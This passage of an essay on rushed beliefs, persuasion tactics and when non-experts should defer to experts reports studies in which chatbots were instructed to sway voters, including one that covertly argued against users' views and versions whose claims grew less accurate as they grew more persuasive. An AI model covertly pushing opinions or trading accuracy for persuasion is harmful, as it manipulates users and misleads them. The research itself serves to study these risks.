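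Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, raised a more practical objection in reply to Alexander. He gets emails every day from people with wild theories about mathematics and physics, and he can't write 25,000 words to each of them. If a specialist has to dismiss most strange theories at a glance, other people probably can't examine them all either.

### When experts analyse the same data

Judging a technical question can be difficult even for experts who work from the same honest data. In a study that Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published in 2018, 61 analysts in 29 teams received the same dataset about football players and referees. Each team had to determine whether referees gave more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin.

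Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams expressed their results as odds ratios, where 1 means skin colour made no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card were twice as high for dark-skinned players. Their estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Much of the work lay in deciding which other facts to take into account, such as a player's position or league, and the 29 teams chose 21 different combinations. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor the teams' ratings of each other's methods explained the differences well.

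In a larger study, published in 2022, Nate Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams use the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Of the more than 1,200 statistical models the teams produced, about 58% showed no clear effect, 25% showed that immigration reduced support and 17% showed that it increased support. About 61% of the teams' conclusions went against the hypothesis and 26% supported it. In the rest, the teams concluded that the data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues recorded each team's decisions, but these decisions, together with the teams' expertise and beliefs, explained less than 5% of the variation in the results.

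The red-card teams agreed more than this might suggest, since no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Both questions also involved data that didn't come from experiments, so analysts had to decide how to separate one cause from many others. Analysts have much less to decide with a large randomised trial that counts deaths, but they face such choices again when they pool small trials. When Alexander pooled 11 studies, whether his first result was significant depended on which outcomes he picked.

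These studies mean that one analysis of observational data can't settle much for an outsider, even if it is competent and honest. If a newspaper had hired one of Silberzahn and colleagues' teams, its readers might have been told either that referees were biased or that there was no good evidence of bias, depending on the team.

### What searching online achieves

Most people who "do their own research" use a search engine rather than analyse data. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested how well this works in five experiments with Americans. Participants read popular articles, most a day or two old, and judged whether the main claim was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. The researchers took the most common verdict among about six professional fact-checkers as the right answer.

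In the first experiment, encouraging about 3,000 participants to search raised the share who rated a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Searching raised that share by 7.1 points. Of those who had correctly rated the article false, 17.6% switched to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true switched to "false". The effect was about the same size three to six months after publication (6.6 points) and for articles about COVID-19 (6.7 points).

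In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Searching raised the share who believed a false article by 10.7 percentage points. The increase appeared among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable news sites, which could mean a single link in the top ten. People who saw only very reliable sites were no more or less likely to believe the article than people who had not searched. Since the researchers did not choose who saw which results, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

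When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". No search containing "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those with both words did. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so searching for it leads mostly to sites that do. Researchers call this lack of reliable results a data void. Someone who searches for such a phrase may find five sites that agree and take them for independent sources, when they may all have copied the same story.

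Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 points in the fifth. It seems to have made them more willing to believe whatever they were reading, and only modestly better at telling true from false. This is a poor result for people trying not to form hasty opinions, because some who had been undecided about a false article ended up believing it.

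These effects are small, and the fact-checkers often disagreed, so the right answers were less certain than they sound. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles on which the fact-checkers agreed more firmly, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant in some of the studies. The experiments ran between 2019 and 2021, and search engines have changed since. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a smaller study, had the opposite result. After 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for more information, their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. But they had already found the videos rather unconvincing, so searching may mostly have confirmed their doubts. Aslett and colleagues' participants had less to go on, and had been told to search but not trained to check a source's reputation.

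### What an amateur can settle in an afternoon

A careful amateur can check what someone found or said. It takes a few minutes to learn that 19% of economists opposed school vouchers, or that a journal has retracted a paper. An hour is usually enough to find out whether a study used people or mice, and how many. Simple arithmetic can also expose a problem. In a Nigerian ivermectin trial, a table seemed to show that 50% of a group of 21 patients had headaches, which is impossible. The most likely explanation was missing data, so the arithmetic was a reason to question the table but not proof that anyone had cheated.

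An amateur can also settle a question if specialists have already settled it and written down the answer. This is why ivermectin was a hard question in the spring of 2021 and is much easier now. Anyone can read Wang and colleagues' summary in a few minutes and learn that 40 trials found no significant effect on deaths. The amateur is relying on the people who checked the trials, but can see how much evidence there is and how wide the margin of error is.

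An afternoon isn't enough to judge a question when good studies conflict and nobody has explained why. Alexander describes trying to find out whether premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual distress, exists only in some cultures. An article in *Slate* claimed that it did and cited five studies, while one in *Vox* claimed that it didn't and cited about as many. To choose between them, a reader would need to judge all of these studies and then find the ones that neither journalist mentioned. An afternoon also isn't enough when a question is so new that the large trials that could answer it don't exist yet, or when the answer depends on whether someone invented the data.

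The sister could spend an afternoon finding the study behind her brother's headline, counting its participants and looking for a review of the research. If there is a good review, she will have an answer she can defend. If there is only the one study, she will have to decide whether the researchers properly allowed for other differences between people, since those who eat a lot of chocolate may also smoke more or exercise less. Silberzahn and colleagues' 29 teams disagreed over the same problem.

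## Who gains from hasty opinions, and how?

A company that sells water filters could profit from the woman who decided that the solvent in her tap water was very dangerous. She is alarmed and knows nothing about safe doses, so she may well buy a filter today. If she spent an afternoon finding out how much of the solvent is harmful, she might decide she didn't need one. The factory that leaked the solvent would rather she spent years unsure whether it harms anyone.

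Salespeople, campaigners and swindlers have several ways to hurry people into an opinion, and researchers have tested most of them. Some companies have also profited by delaying an opinion that the evidence already supported.

### Telling one side first

The simplest method is to leave out the opposing arguments. People in the school-merger experiment didn't notice when half the arguments were missing, but noticing may not help much. In 1996 Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky had people read about legal disputes and predict how a jury would decide. Some participants read only one party's arguments and could see that the other party's were missing. They still leaned towards the party whose arguments they had read, and they were more confident and less accurate than people who had read both sides.

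Doctors faced a similar problem with antidepressants. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, including the disappointing ones. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were published as failures. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94% had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

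The drugs worked better than placebos on average, but the published trials made the benefit look about a third larger than it was. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of this was due to the companies and how much to journals rejecting dull results. Either way, the companies gained, and no doctor could have detected the exaggeration by reading the journals more carefully.

Reaching people first is a less reliable way to influence them than leaving information out. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2010) showed people opposing messages about political issues, sometimes days or weeks apart. Most people gave more weight to the later message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. The exceptions were people who had thought the first message through and formed an opinion as they read it. Campaigners who reach people early therefore gain most if those people also commit to a position,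 which may be one reason to ask for a signature on the spot.

### A story that explains everything

A one-sided case works better if the listener feels no need to look further. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains how someone might bring this about. Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so people need a quick way to tell when they have thought about something enough. Nguyen suggests that they keep thinking while they are confused and stop once the matter seems clear. This usually makes sense, because people tend to find things clear when they understand them. But people can also find something clear without understanding it, and anyone who can produce that feeling can get them to stop before they notice the flaws in the case.

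Nguyen works out how to fake the feeling of understanding by asking what real understanding is like. When people come to understand something, facts that had seemed unrelated suddenly fit together, which is a pleasure. They can then quickly sort new cases, explain them and pass the explanations on. A manipulator should therefore offer a few simple categories and an explanation that is easy to apply to anything new. This is easier than teaching the truth because the story need not be accurate. Its author can make it as simple as they like, and it only has to seem right until the listener stops checking.

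One of Nguyen's examples is the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose broadcasts Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella studied. Limbaugh presented politics as a life-or-death struggle between his side and its enemies, which gave listeners a ready explanation for almost any disagreement. A host can also protect such a story by warning listeners that the liberal media will accuse him of lying. When the accusation comes, it looks like a correct prediction, and listeners have a reason to trust him more. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential pre-emption.

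Sometimes nobody intends to mislead. At a university where Nguyen once worked, staff entered students' test scores into a database as evidence that a class taught skills such as critical thinking and moral reflection. The database then counted the scores as evidence that the department, and ultimately the whole university, was achieving its aims. Each step was easy to explain, so staff had little reason to ask whether a multiple-choice test can measure moral reflection.

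Nguyen presents all this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. Frauhammer and Neubaum (2023), in *Metacognitive effects of attitudinal (in)congruence on social media*, tested something close to it. They showed 1,258 people a political post with six comments that either all agreed or all disagreed with the reader's view. People who saw agreeing comments found them easier to read, rated their own knowledge of the issue higher and were more willing to take political action, although neither set of comments should have taught them more. The differences were small. The average person in the agreeing group rated their knowledge higher than about 59% of the other group did. The study also had no group that read neutral comments, so the disagreeing comments may have lowered people's confidence, rather than the agreeing ones having raised it. Ease of reading was only weakly related to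 how much people thought they knew.

Nguyen advises people to be suspicious of ideas that are effortless and seem to explain everything, but good theories can feel like this too. The germ theory of disease made sense of many illnesses at once. Still, evidence could have counted against it, for example if surgeons had cleaned their instruments and just as many patients had caught infections. Hardly any evidence could count against the story about the liberal media, because its believers could explain criticism as malice and silence as a cover-up.

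### Saying it again

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, an effect called the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read a list of obscure claims, then later see the same claims mixed with new ones and rate how true each seems. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature. After correction for this, the estimated effect size was 0.37, meaning that the average repeated statement seemed truer than about 64% of new ones.

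The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. According to research Nguyen cites, this rule works well as long as most of what people hear is true. An advertiser or propagandist can exploit it by repeating something false.

Repeating a statement more often makes it seem truer, but each repetition adds less. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, and the second showing made the most difference. The effect also fades. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately, then after a day, a week and a month. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones at every test, but the difference shrank as the delay grew. Averaged over the four tests, the ratings were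 4.52 out of 7 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones.

More harmful claims also seem truer when repeated. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, included claims such as that a few Wall Street bankers had secretly arranged the 2008 financial crisis. On a scale from 1 to 6, seeing a claim once before raised its average truth rating from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy claims and from 2.80 to 2.95 for trivia. A change that small probably moved few people from doubt to belief.

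Ye and colleagues' results suggest other limits. Researchers usually choose statements that participants can't judge from what they know. The effect was less than half as large for news headlines as for standard statements such as trivia, and it almost disappeared when people had to judge whether each statement was true the first time they saw it. When people learned that a statement was false, for example from a correction, they later tended to rate it as less true than a new one. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. Most of the studies also had weaknesses, usually because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance.

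Even if repetition makes a claim only slightly more believable, someone who can repeat it to millions of people for decades can profit. From the 1920s, the makers of the mouthwash Listerine advertised it as a protection against colds and sore throats. In 1975 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled that it did not protect against either. The FTC thought people would go on believing the claim after the advertisements stopped, so it ordered the company to correct the claim in its next $10 million of advertising. Nobody can say how much of the belief came from repetition alone, because the advertisements also gave people reasons to believe the claim.

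### Before the offer ends

Suppose the filter salesman tells the woman that the price is $400 today and $500 from tomorrow. She thinks there is a 20% chance of finding the same filter elsewhere for $300. If she shops around and then buys, she has a 20% chance of saving $100 and an 80% chance of paying $100 extra, so she loses $60 on average. It seems sensible to buy now, before she has found out whether she needs a filter at all. Mark Armstrong and Jidong Zhou (2016) showed mathematically why sellers make such offers. A customer who leaves to look around may not come back, so a seller often gains by charging more to those who do.

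The deadline is often fake. Arunesh Mathur and colleagues (2019) searched about 11,000 shopping websites and found countdown timers on roughly 360 of them. On more than a third of those sites, the offer was still available after the timer ran out, or the timer started again.

Swindlers have more reason than shops to hurry people, since a victim who checks with a friend or a regulator may discover the fraud. The FTC lists pressure to act immediately among the main signs of a scam. In 2024 Americans reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses to the agency, including $5.7 billion from investment scams. In 2019 Britain's financial and pensions regulators reported that 24% of the people they surveyed would decide on a pension offer within a day. Victims of pension fraud had lost an average of £82,000 the year before, which the regulators estimated would take 22 years to save.

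These figures show that hurrying is risky, but not how much of the loss it causes. Helen Jones and colleagues (2019) tested time pressure directly by asking 224 people to judge whether emails were genuine or fraudulent. Those told to answer quickly made more mistakes. The evidence from workplaces is less clear. Emma Williams and colleagues (2018) analysed nine phishing emails that an employer had sent to about 62,000 staff as a test. They looked at urgency and authority, and their main finding was that staff were more likely to click when an email seemed to come from someone in authority.

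Swindlers usually combine methods. In a 2006 study for the American brokerage industry's regulator, researchers heard investment fraudsters on undercover recordings promise riches, claim expertise, say that everyone else was buying and warn that supplies were short. The same project found that victims of investment fraud scored better than non-victims on questions about finance. Knowing something about investments may have made them more willing to judge an offer for themselves.

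### A chatbot with a case to make

A chatbot can tell one side of a story fluently and, unlike an advertisement, can answer the listener's objections. In 2024, researchers had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

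*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Averaged across versions of the experiment, they moved 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side compared with people who had no such conversation. About 40% of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained a month later.

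Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling the chatbot to argue with facts and evidence helped more, making it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. The more checkable claims a chatbot made, the more it tended to persuade.

But the more persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were mostly accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were mostly accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average version.

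The false claims did not seem to be the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the British and the American research, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It’s not like lies are more compelling than truth". A chatbot producing as many facts as possible may run out of good ones.

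*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people, including 56 elite debaters who had each prepared for about eight hours. The chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Their advantage seemed to come from speed. When the researchers made a chatbot write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without those limits.

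The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a participant talking to the unrestricted chatbot was given a new claim roughly every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check each one. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they were told was false, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But someone who wants a vote or a payment only needs the opinion to last until they get it. In another of these experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to the chatbot raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a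 professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving, but the charity had already received the first gifts.

In all these experiments, researchers recruited people for the conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and got American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight more weeks. One version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

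The eight weeks of quiet argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from no effect, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The quiet version had little effect partly because it rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it do so. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics, but by the end 40% of users had still seen no mention. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would have been only about 0.057 standard deviations for them, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. So a company that wanted to change people's politics through a chatbot would do much better to get them to discuss politics openly with it than to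 slip arguments into chats about holidays, though the people who agree to such discussions may be a small and unusual group.

### Selling doubt

Others can also gain when people hold back their judgement. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway use the tobacco companies' own documents, which lawsuits had made public, to describe how the industry profited from uncertainty.

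By the early 1950s, studies of patients in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company and reported that it tended to confirm the link. Later that year, scientists announced that cigarette tar painted on the backs of mice had caused tumours. In December the heads of the major cigarette companies met in New York to plan a response with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

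In January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that scientists disagreed about the causes of lung cancer and that there was no proof smoking was one. They also promised to pay for research. A smoker who decided to wait for better evidence would have felt careful while continuing to smoke.

The companies kept this up after 1964, when the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the facts the public already knew. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described its strategy over nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled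 that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

Oreskes and Conway point out that the tobacco industry rarely needed to invent its questions. Scientists did not know why most smokers never get lung cancer, for example. From 1979 R.J. Reynolds spent $45 million on a medical research programme under Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and much of the work was respectable. But a sound study of some other cause of disease could still help a lawyer argue that cigarettes were not to blame.

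Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that someone creates on purpose to delay a conclusion the evidence already supports. Outsiders usually can't read the private memos that would prove it, but they can look for signs such as whether the doubters say what evidence would change their minds, which honest doubters usually can. Many people who doubted that ivermectin works against Covid asked for large, careful trials, and the trials answered the question. The tobacco companies promised to help find out whether smoking was harmful, but when studies of patients, experiments on animals and official reviews all found evidence that it was, they still said the harm was unproven.

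It also helps to look at what the doubter wants people to do in the meantime. If scientists are unsure how harmful cigarettes are, cigarettes may be more or less harmful than the studies suggest, and someone who is honestly uncertain takes both possibilities seriously. The tobacco companies mentioned only that cigarettes might be less harmful, and in effect always advised people to carry on smoking.

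A doubter's financial interest is a reason to look more closely at their argument, but it doesn't mean they are wrong. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, was a paid consultant to the British tobacco industry. In the late 1950s he argued that some people might have genes that both make them want to smoke and give them lung cancer. This was a real possibility that the earlier studies of patients couldn't rule out by themselves.

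Fisher's idea was also definite enough for others to test. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated that if smokers are nine times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, and a gene explains all of the difference, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Even if every smoker had it, no more than one non-smoker in nine could. Nobody knew of a gene like that. Heavy smokers had an even higher risk, so the gap between how common the gene was among them and among non-smokers would have to be even larger.

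The woman with solvent in her water could similarly ask the factory what result would convince it that the solvent was doing harm. If the factory names one, she can look for it or wait for it. If the factory only says that more research is needed, she has learned little about the solvent, but she has a reason not to let the factory decide how long she waits.

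## Should a non-expert judge, defer or suspend judgement?

The woman with solvent in her water still has to decide what to think while she waits. She could study the research and judge for herself whether two micrograms a litre is dangerous, believe what most toxicologists believe, or leave the question open. Teachers usually encourage the first option, but Michael Huemer (2005) argues in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* that it is usually the worst of the three.

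### Huemer's argument

Huemer calls the three strategies critical thinking, credulity and scepticism. Critical thinking means assessing the evidence and arguments while giving no weight to whether an expert accepts the conclusion. Credulity means finding out what the experts think, ideally from a poll, and believing what most of them believe. Scepticism means suspending judgement without looking into the matter.

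He has in mind someone who wants a true belief but would rather have no belief than a false one. This person has ordinary abilities and no important evidence that the experts lack. The experts are intelligent and well informed, and have spent a long time on the issue.

1. You should use whichever method is most likely to give you true beliefs and keep you from false ones. If you could use only one of two instruments, and one was right 80% of the time and the other 60%, you would never choose the second, even if it was your own eyes.
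2. Suppose the experts agree, but you weigh the arguments yourself. If you come to agree with them, you have gained nothing. If you come to disagree, the mistake is probably yours. If you can't decide, you have probably missed a true belief.
3. Suppose the experts are split, and you weigh the arguments yourself. If you can't decide, you are where you would have been if you had suspended judgement at the start. If you reach a view, you have little reason to trust it, because people with more knowledge and time could not settle the question.
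4. So you should accept the experts' view when they agree and suspend judgement when they don't. Weighing the arguments yourself doesn't improve your chances in either case.

Most people accept that non-experts should defer to experts about medicine. Few would tell a friend with chronic stomach pains to ignore the doctors and diagnose himself. Huemer sees no obvious reason to treat gun control or creationism differently.

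He also thinks that teachers of critical thinking don't trust it themselves. A student who has passed a course in critical thinking might study a debate about the nature of morality and tell his professor which side is right. The professor would hardly adopt the view on his word, even knowing that he was sincere and did his best. If the professor doesn't think the method is reliable in the student's hands, it is hard to see why the student should.

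### Nine experts and a layperson

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand. A non-expert who studied the evidence would get it right 60% of the time. Nine experts would each get it right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the non-expert instead adopted the majority view of the experts, she would be right about 90% of the time, because that is the chance that at least five of the nine are right.

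She now gets 1 point for a true belief, loses 3 for a false one, and gets 0 for having no belief. Holding a belief that has probability *p* of being true earns her *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 points on average. This is above zero only if *p* is more than 0.75.

| Strategy | Chance of being right | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trust her own judgement | 60% | −0.6 |
| Believe one expert | 70% | −0.2 |
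| Suspend judgement | – | 0 |
| Believe the majority of nine independent experts | 90% | +0.6 |
| Believe the majority, when they share a source on half of all questions | 80% | +0.2 |
| Believe the majority, when they always share a source | 70% | −0.2 |

The last two rows show the effect of shared errors. Suppose the nine experts repeat the same textbook on half of all questions, and the textbook is right 70% of the time. The majority is then no more accurate than a single expert on those questions, and its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. If the experts relied on the textbook for more than three-quarters of questions, she would do better to suspend judgement.

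Unanimity can then be a bad sign. Independent experts of this quality would all agree only about 4% of the time, so if all nine agree, they have probably all used the textbook. When they use it on half of all questions, a unanimous view is right only 71% of the time, while a six-to-three majority is right 93% of the time. Real experts, though, are often unanimous because the question is easy for anyone who has studied it. If each were right 99% of the time, all nine would give the right answer about 91% of the time, even without a shared source.

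If the experts are independent and she can see how they voted, she can do better than the 0.6 in the table. She should suspend judgement when the majority is five to four, because such a majority is right only 70% of the time, and believe any larger majority. This is close to Huemer's advice.

But the advice to suspend judgement depends on how bad it is to be wrong. If a false belief lost only 1 point, any belief more likely to be true than false would gain points on average, and the woman would gain 0.2 by trusting herself. Huemer accepts that people who mind error less should settle for a weaker consensus. He finds it hard to see how critical thinking could ever be the best choice. It would be if the experts were evenly split, she was still right 60% of the time, and mistakes mattered little, but she would rarely have grounds to think she was right that often on a question the experts couldn't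 settle.

### Specialists defer too

Specialists defer to others all the time, though deferring may seem lazy or childish. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors about the lifespan of certain short-lived particles. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and so did collecting the data. One of the five groups that analysed the data spent another 60 person-years. Many of the authors would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. They were all experimenters, so none could have made the changes in theory that their results might require.

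Hardwig thinks a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to think somebody else has it. He believes in relativity but doubts he could ever follow the mathematics, because he struggled with first-year calculus. If beliefs like this were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each could check a smaller share of what was known. He calls thinking for oneself about everything a "romantic ideal" that would leave people with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

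In his view, a layperson can raise an objection but must let the experts decide whether it is a good one, since only they fully understand what it would affect. So the layperson may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to them. When the experts disagree, a rational layperson suspends judgement or, if that is impossible or undesirable, admits that their choice has no rational basis.

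Hardwig also claims that an expert's word is not itself evidence for what the expert says. Other philosophers have mostly dropped this claim. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, argues that rejecting it avoids the paradoxes in Hardwig's position while keeping his point that people depend on experts. Alex Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, says that a reliable person's testimony is evidence in a perfectly good sense. The worked example also treats testimony as evidence, because each expert's answer makes one side more probable.

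### Russell's more modest rules

Bertrand Russell had proposed a less strict standard in the 1920s. Patheos' *Skepticism and Consensus* quotes a passage in which he says non-experts must accept a unanimous expert opinion as more likely to be right than its opposite. His *Sceptical Essays* (1928) gives three rules. When the experts agree, nobody can be certain of the opposite opinion. When they disagree, a non-expert can't be certain of any opinion. When they all think there are no sufficient grounds for a positive opinion, "the ordinary man would do well to suspend his judgment".

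The first two rules forbid only certainty. Someone who has read about a question that divides economists could be 80% confident of an answer without breaking Russell's rules, but Huemer would have that person suspend judgement. If the researchers disagreed, the man who gave up chocolate broke the second rule by being quite sure.

The third rule applies when experts agree that nobody knows the answer yet, which is easy to confuse with disagreement. A layperson who suspends judgement for this reason is deferring to the experts' consensus. This is usually a safer reason to suspend judgement than seeing two experts argue on television, since they may not represent a real split in the field.

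### Giving your own view a little weight

Huemer argues that non-experts should defer to the experts without also counting their own impression of the evidence. He says that impression deserves less weight than a typical expert's, so it will hardly matter once they have counted all the experts' impressions. A perfect reasoner would still gain a little by including it, but real people tend to give their own impressions too much weight, and he thinks the gain isn't worth that risk.

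The example with nine independent experts supports him. The woman's view deserves a little less than half the weight of one expert's, so it can't overturn even a five-to-four majority. It can raise her confidence above 75%, though, because a five-to-four majority that she agrees with is right 78% of the time. Using her view this way would gain her about 0.015 points per question. If she instead trusted her own view whenever the experts split five to four, she would lose about 0.15 points per question.

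Her view matters more if she has only one expert to go on. If the expert is right 70% of the time, neither is reliable enough alone, but when they agree they are right 78% of the time. She should believe the answer in those cases and suspend judgement when they disagree. The philosopher Arnon Keren similarly thinks people do better to suspend judgement in at least some cases where they disagree with an expert, a view Linda Zagzebski (2014) discusses in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*.

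Zagzebski replies that an expert can also say that the evidence is inconclusive, so people who want the best record should suspend judgement when the expert does. This works if the expert admits doubt when there is reason for it, but an expert who always gives an answer and is right 70% of the time does not. With a more reliable expert, the non-expert's view hardly matters. If the expert is right 95% of the time, he will still be right about 93% of the time when she disagrees with him.

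Zagzebski thinks an authority's belief should replace your own reasons rather than add to them. Thomas Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, defends the same view with the example of Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic. Bryan says that 175,998 plus 22,453 is 198,451. If you work it out yourself, getting the same answer changes nothing, and getting a different one probably means you have made a mistake.

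The example depends on Bryan having all the information you have. A patient may know something her doctor has not heard, such as that her headaches began when she changed jobs. This gives her a reason to tell the doctor before accepting the diagnosis, but not to diagnose herself.

Grundmann also gives an example in which an expert has a credence of 0.55 in a claim and a layperson has a credence of 0.1. If the layperson trusts the expert twice as much as herself, her weighted average is 0.4, so she leans against the claim although the expert leans towards it. This isn't very worrying, since neither 0.55 nor 0.4 amounts to an opinion. But if the expert's credence had been 0.95, the same weights would give 0.67, and she would doubt something the expert had good reason to be sure of.

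Jennifer Lackey, a critic of this view, thinks people may reject an expert's claim when it is obviously absurd. Grundmann answers that true claims often look absurd to laypeople. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant on a game show picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and lets the contestant switch to the last door. Switching raises the chance of winning from one-third to two-thirds, yet about 85% of people in experiments don't switch.

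Worsnip thinks Lackey's objection works better against a single expert than against a consensus. It is hard to imagine nearly all the genuine experts in a field agreeing on something absurd, and if they did, it might still be right to believe them.

### Can a non-expert accept the argument?

Huemer's advice to defer to experts seems to defeat itself. He says that most philosophers favour critical thinking, so a layperson who follows the experts should reject his argument. He replies that he is addressing philosophers, who can't settle the matter by polling each other. If they come to agree with him, they can tell everyone else, who will then have good reason to believe his conclusion.

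This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't yet give a layperson a reason to accept the argument. Philosophers still disagree about whether people should ever set their own judgement aside completely, so by Huemer's own rule a layperson should suspend judgement on that question. But Worsnip thinks it is hard to deny the weaker claim that people should give significant weight to the testimony of genuine experts. A layperson can accept that weaker claim on authority.

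### Choosing whom to believe

Another objection is that nobody can defer without thinking critically first. Anand Vaidya (2013), in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, points out that a person who defers has to identify the relevant experts and, if there is no poll, work out what most of them believe. He cites a fuller discussion by Juho Ritola, who argues that reasonable credulity always involves critical thinking, so thinking critically can't be irresponsible.

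The objection is correct, but it weakens the argument less than it seems to. Huemer uses "critical thinking" to mean weighing the evidence on the issue itself, and a woman who checks whether a toxicologist has published research on the solvent isn't doing that. Grundmann makes this distinction explicit. He thinks laypeople should set aside their own reasons about the subject but may still assess the experts by things such as their credentials, signs of bribery or what their colleagues think of them.

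His example is Peter Duesberg, a well-known molecular biologist who denied that a virus causes AIDS. Duesberg influenced the South African government, which failed to provide drugs that could have prevented hundreds of thousands of deaths. Most laypeople couldn't have assessed his biology, but they could have learned that his colleagues had considered and rejected his arguments. Laypeople can't always judge experts so easily, and how well they can do it is a difficult question.

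Some critics think Huemer's definition is too narrow. *Critical thinking and epistemic responsibility* (2013) contends that real critical thinkers don't reject all reliance on authority. In *Justificationist social epistemology and critical thinking*, Ritola argues that critical thinkers should consider evidence about how well people reason. A critical thinker who learned that she is right 60% of the time and the majority of experts is right 90% of the time would therefore defer to them. On this view, these critics and Huemer would give her the same advice about the solvent and disagree mainly about whether deferring should be called critical thinking.

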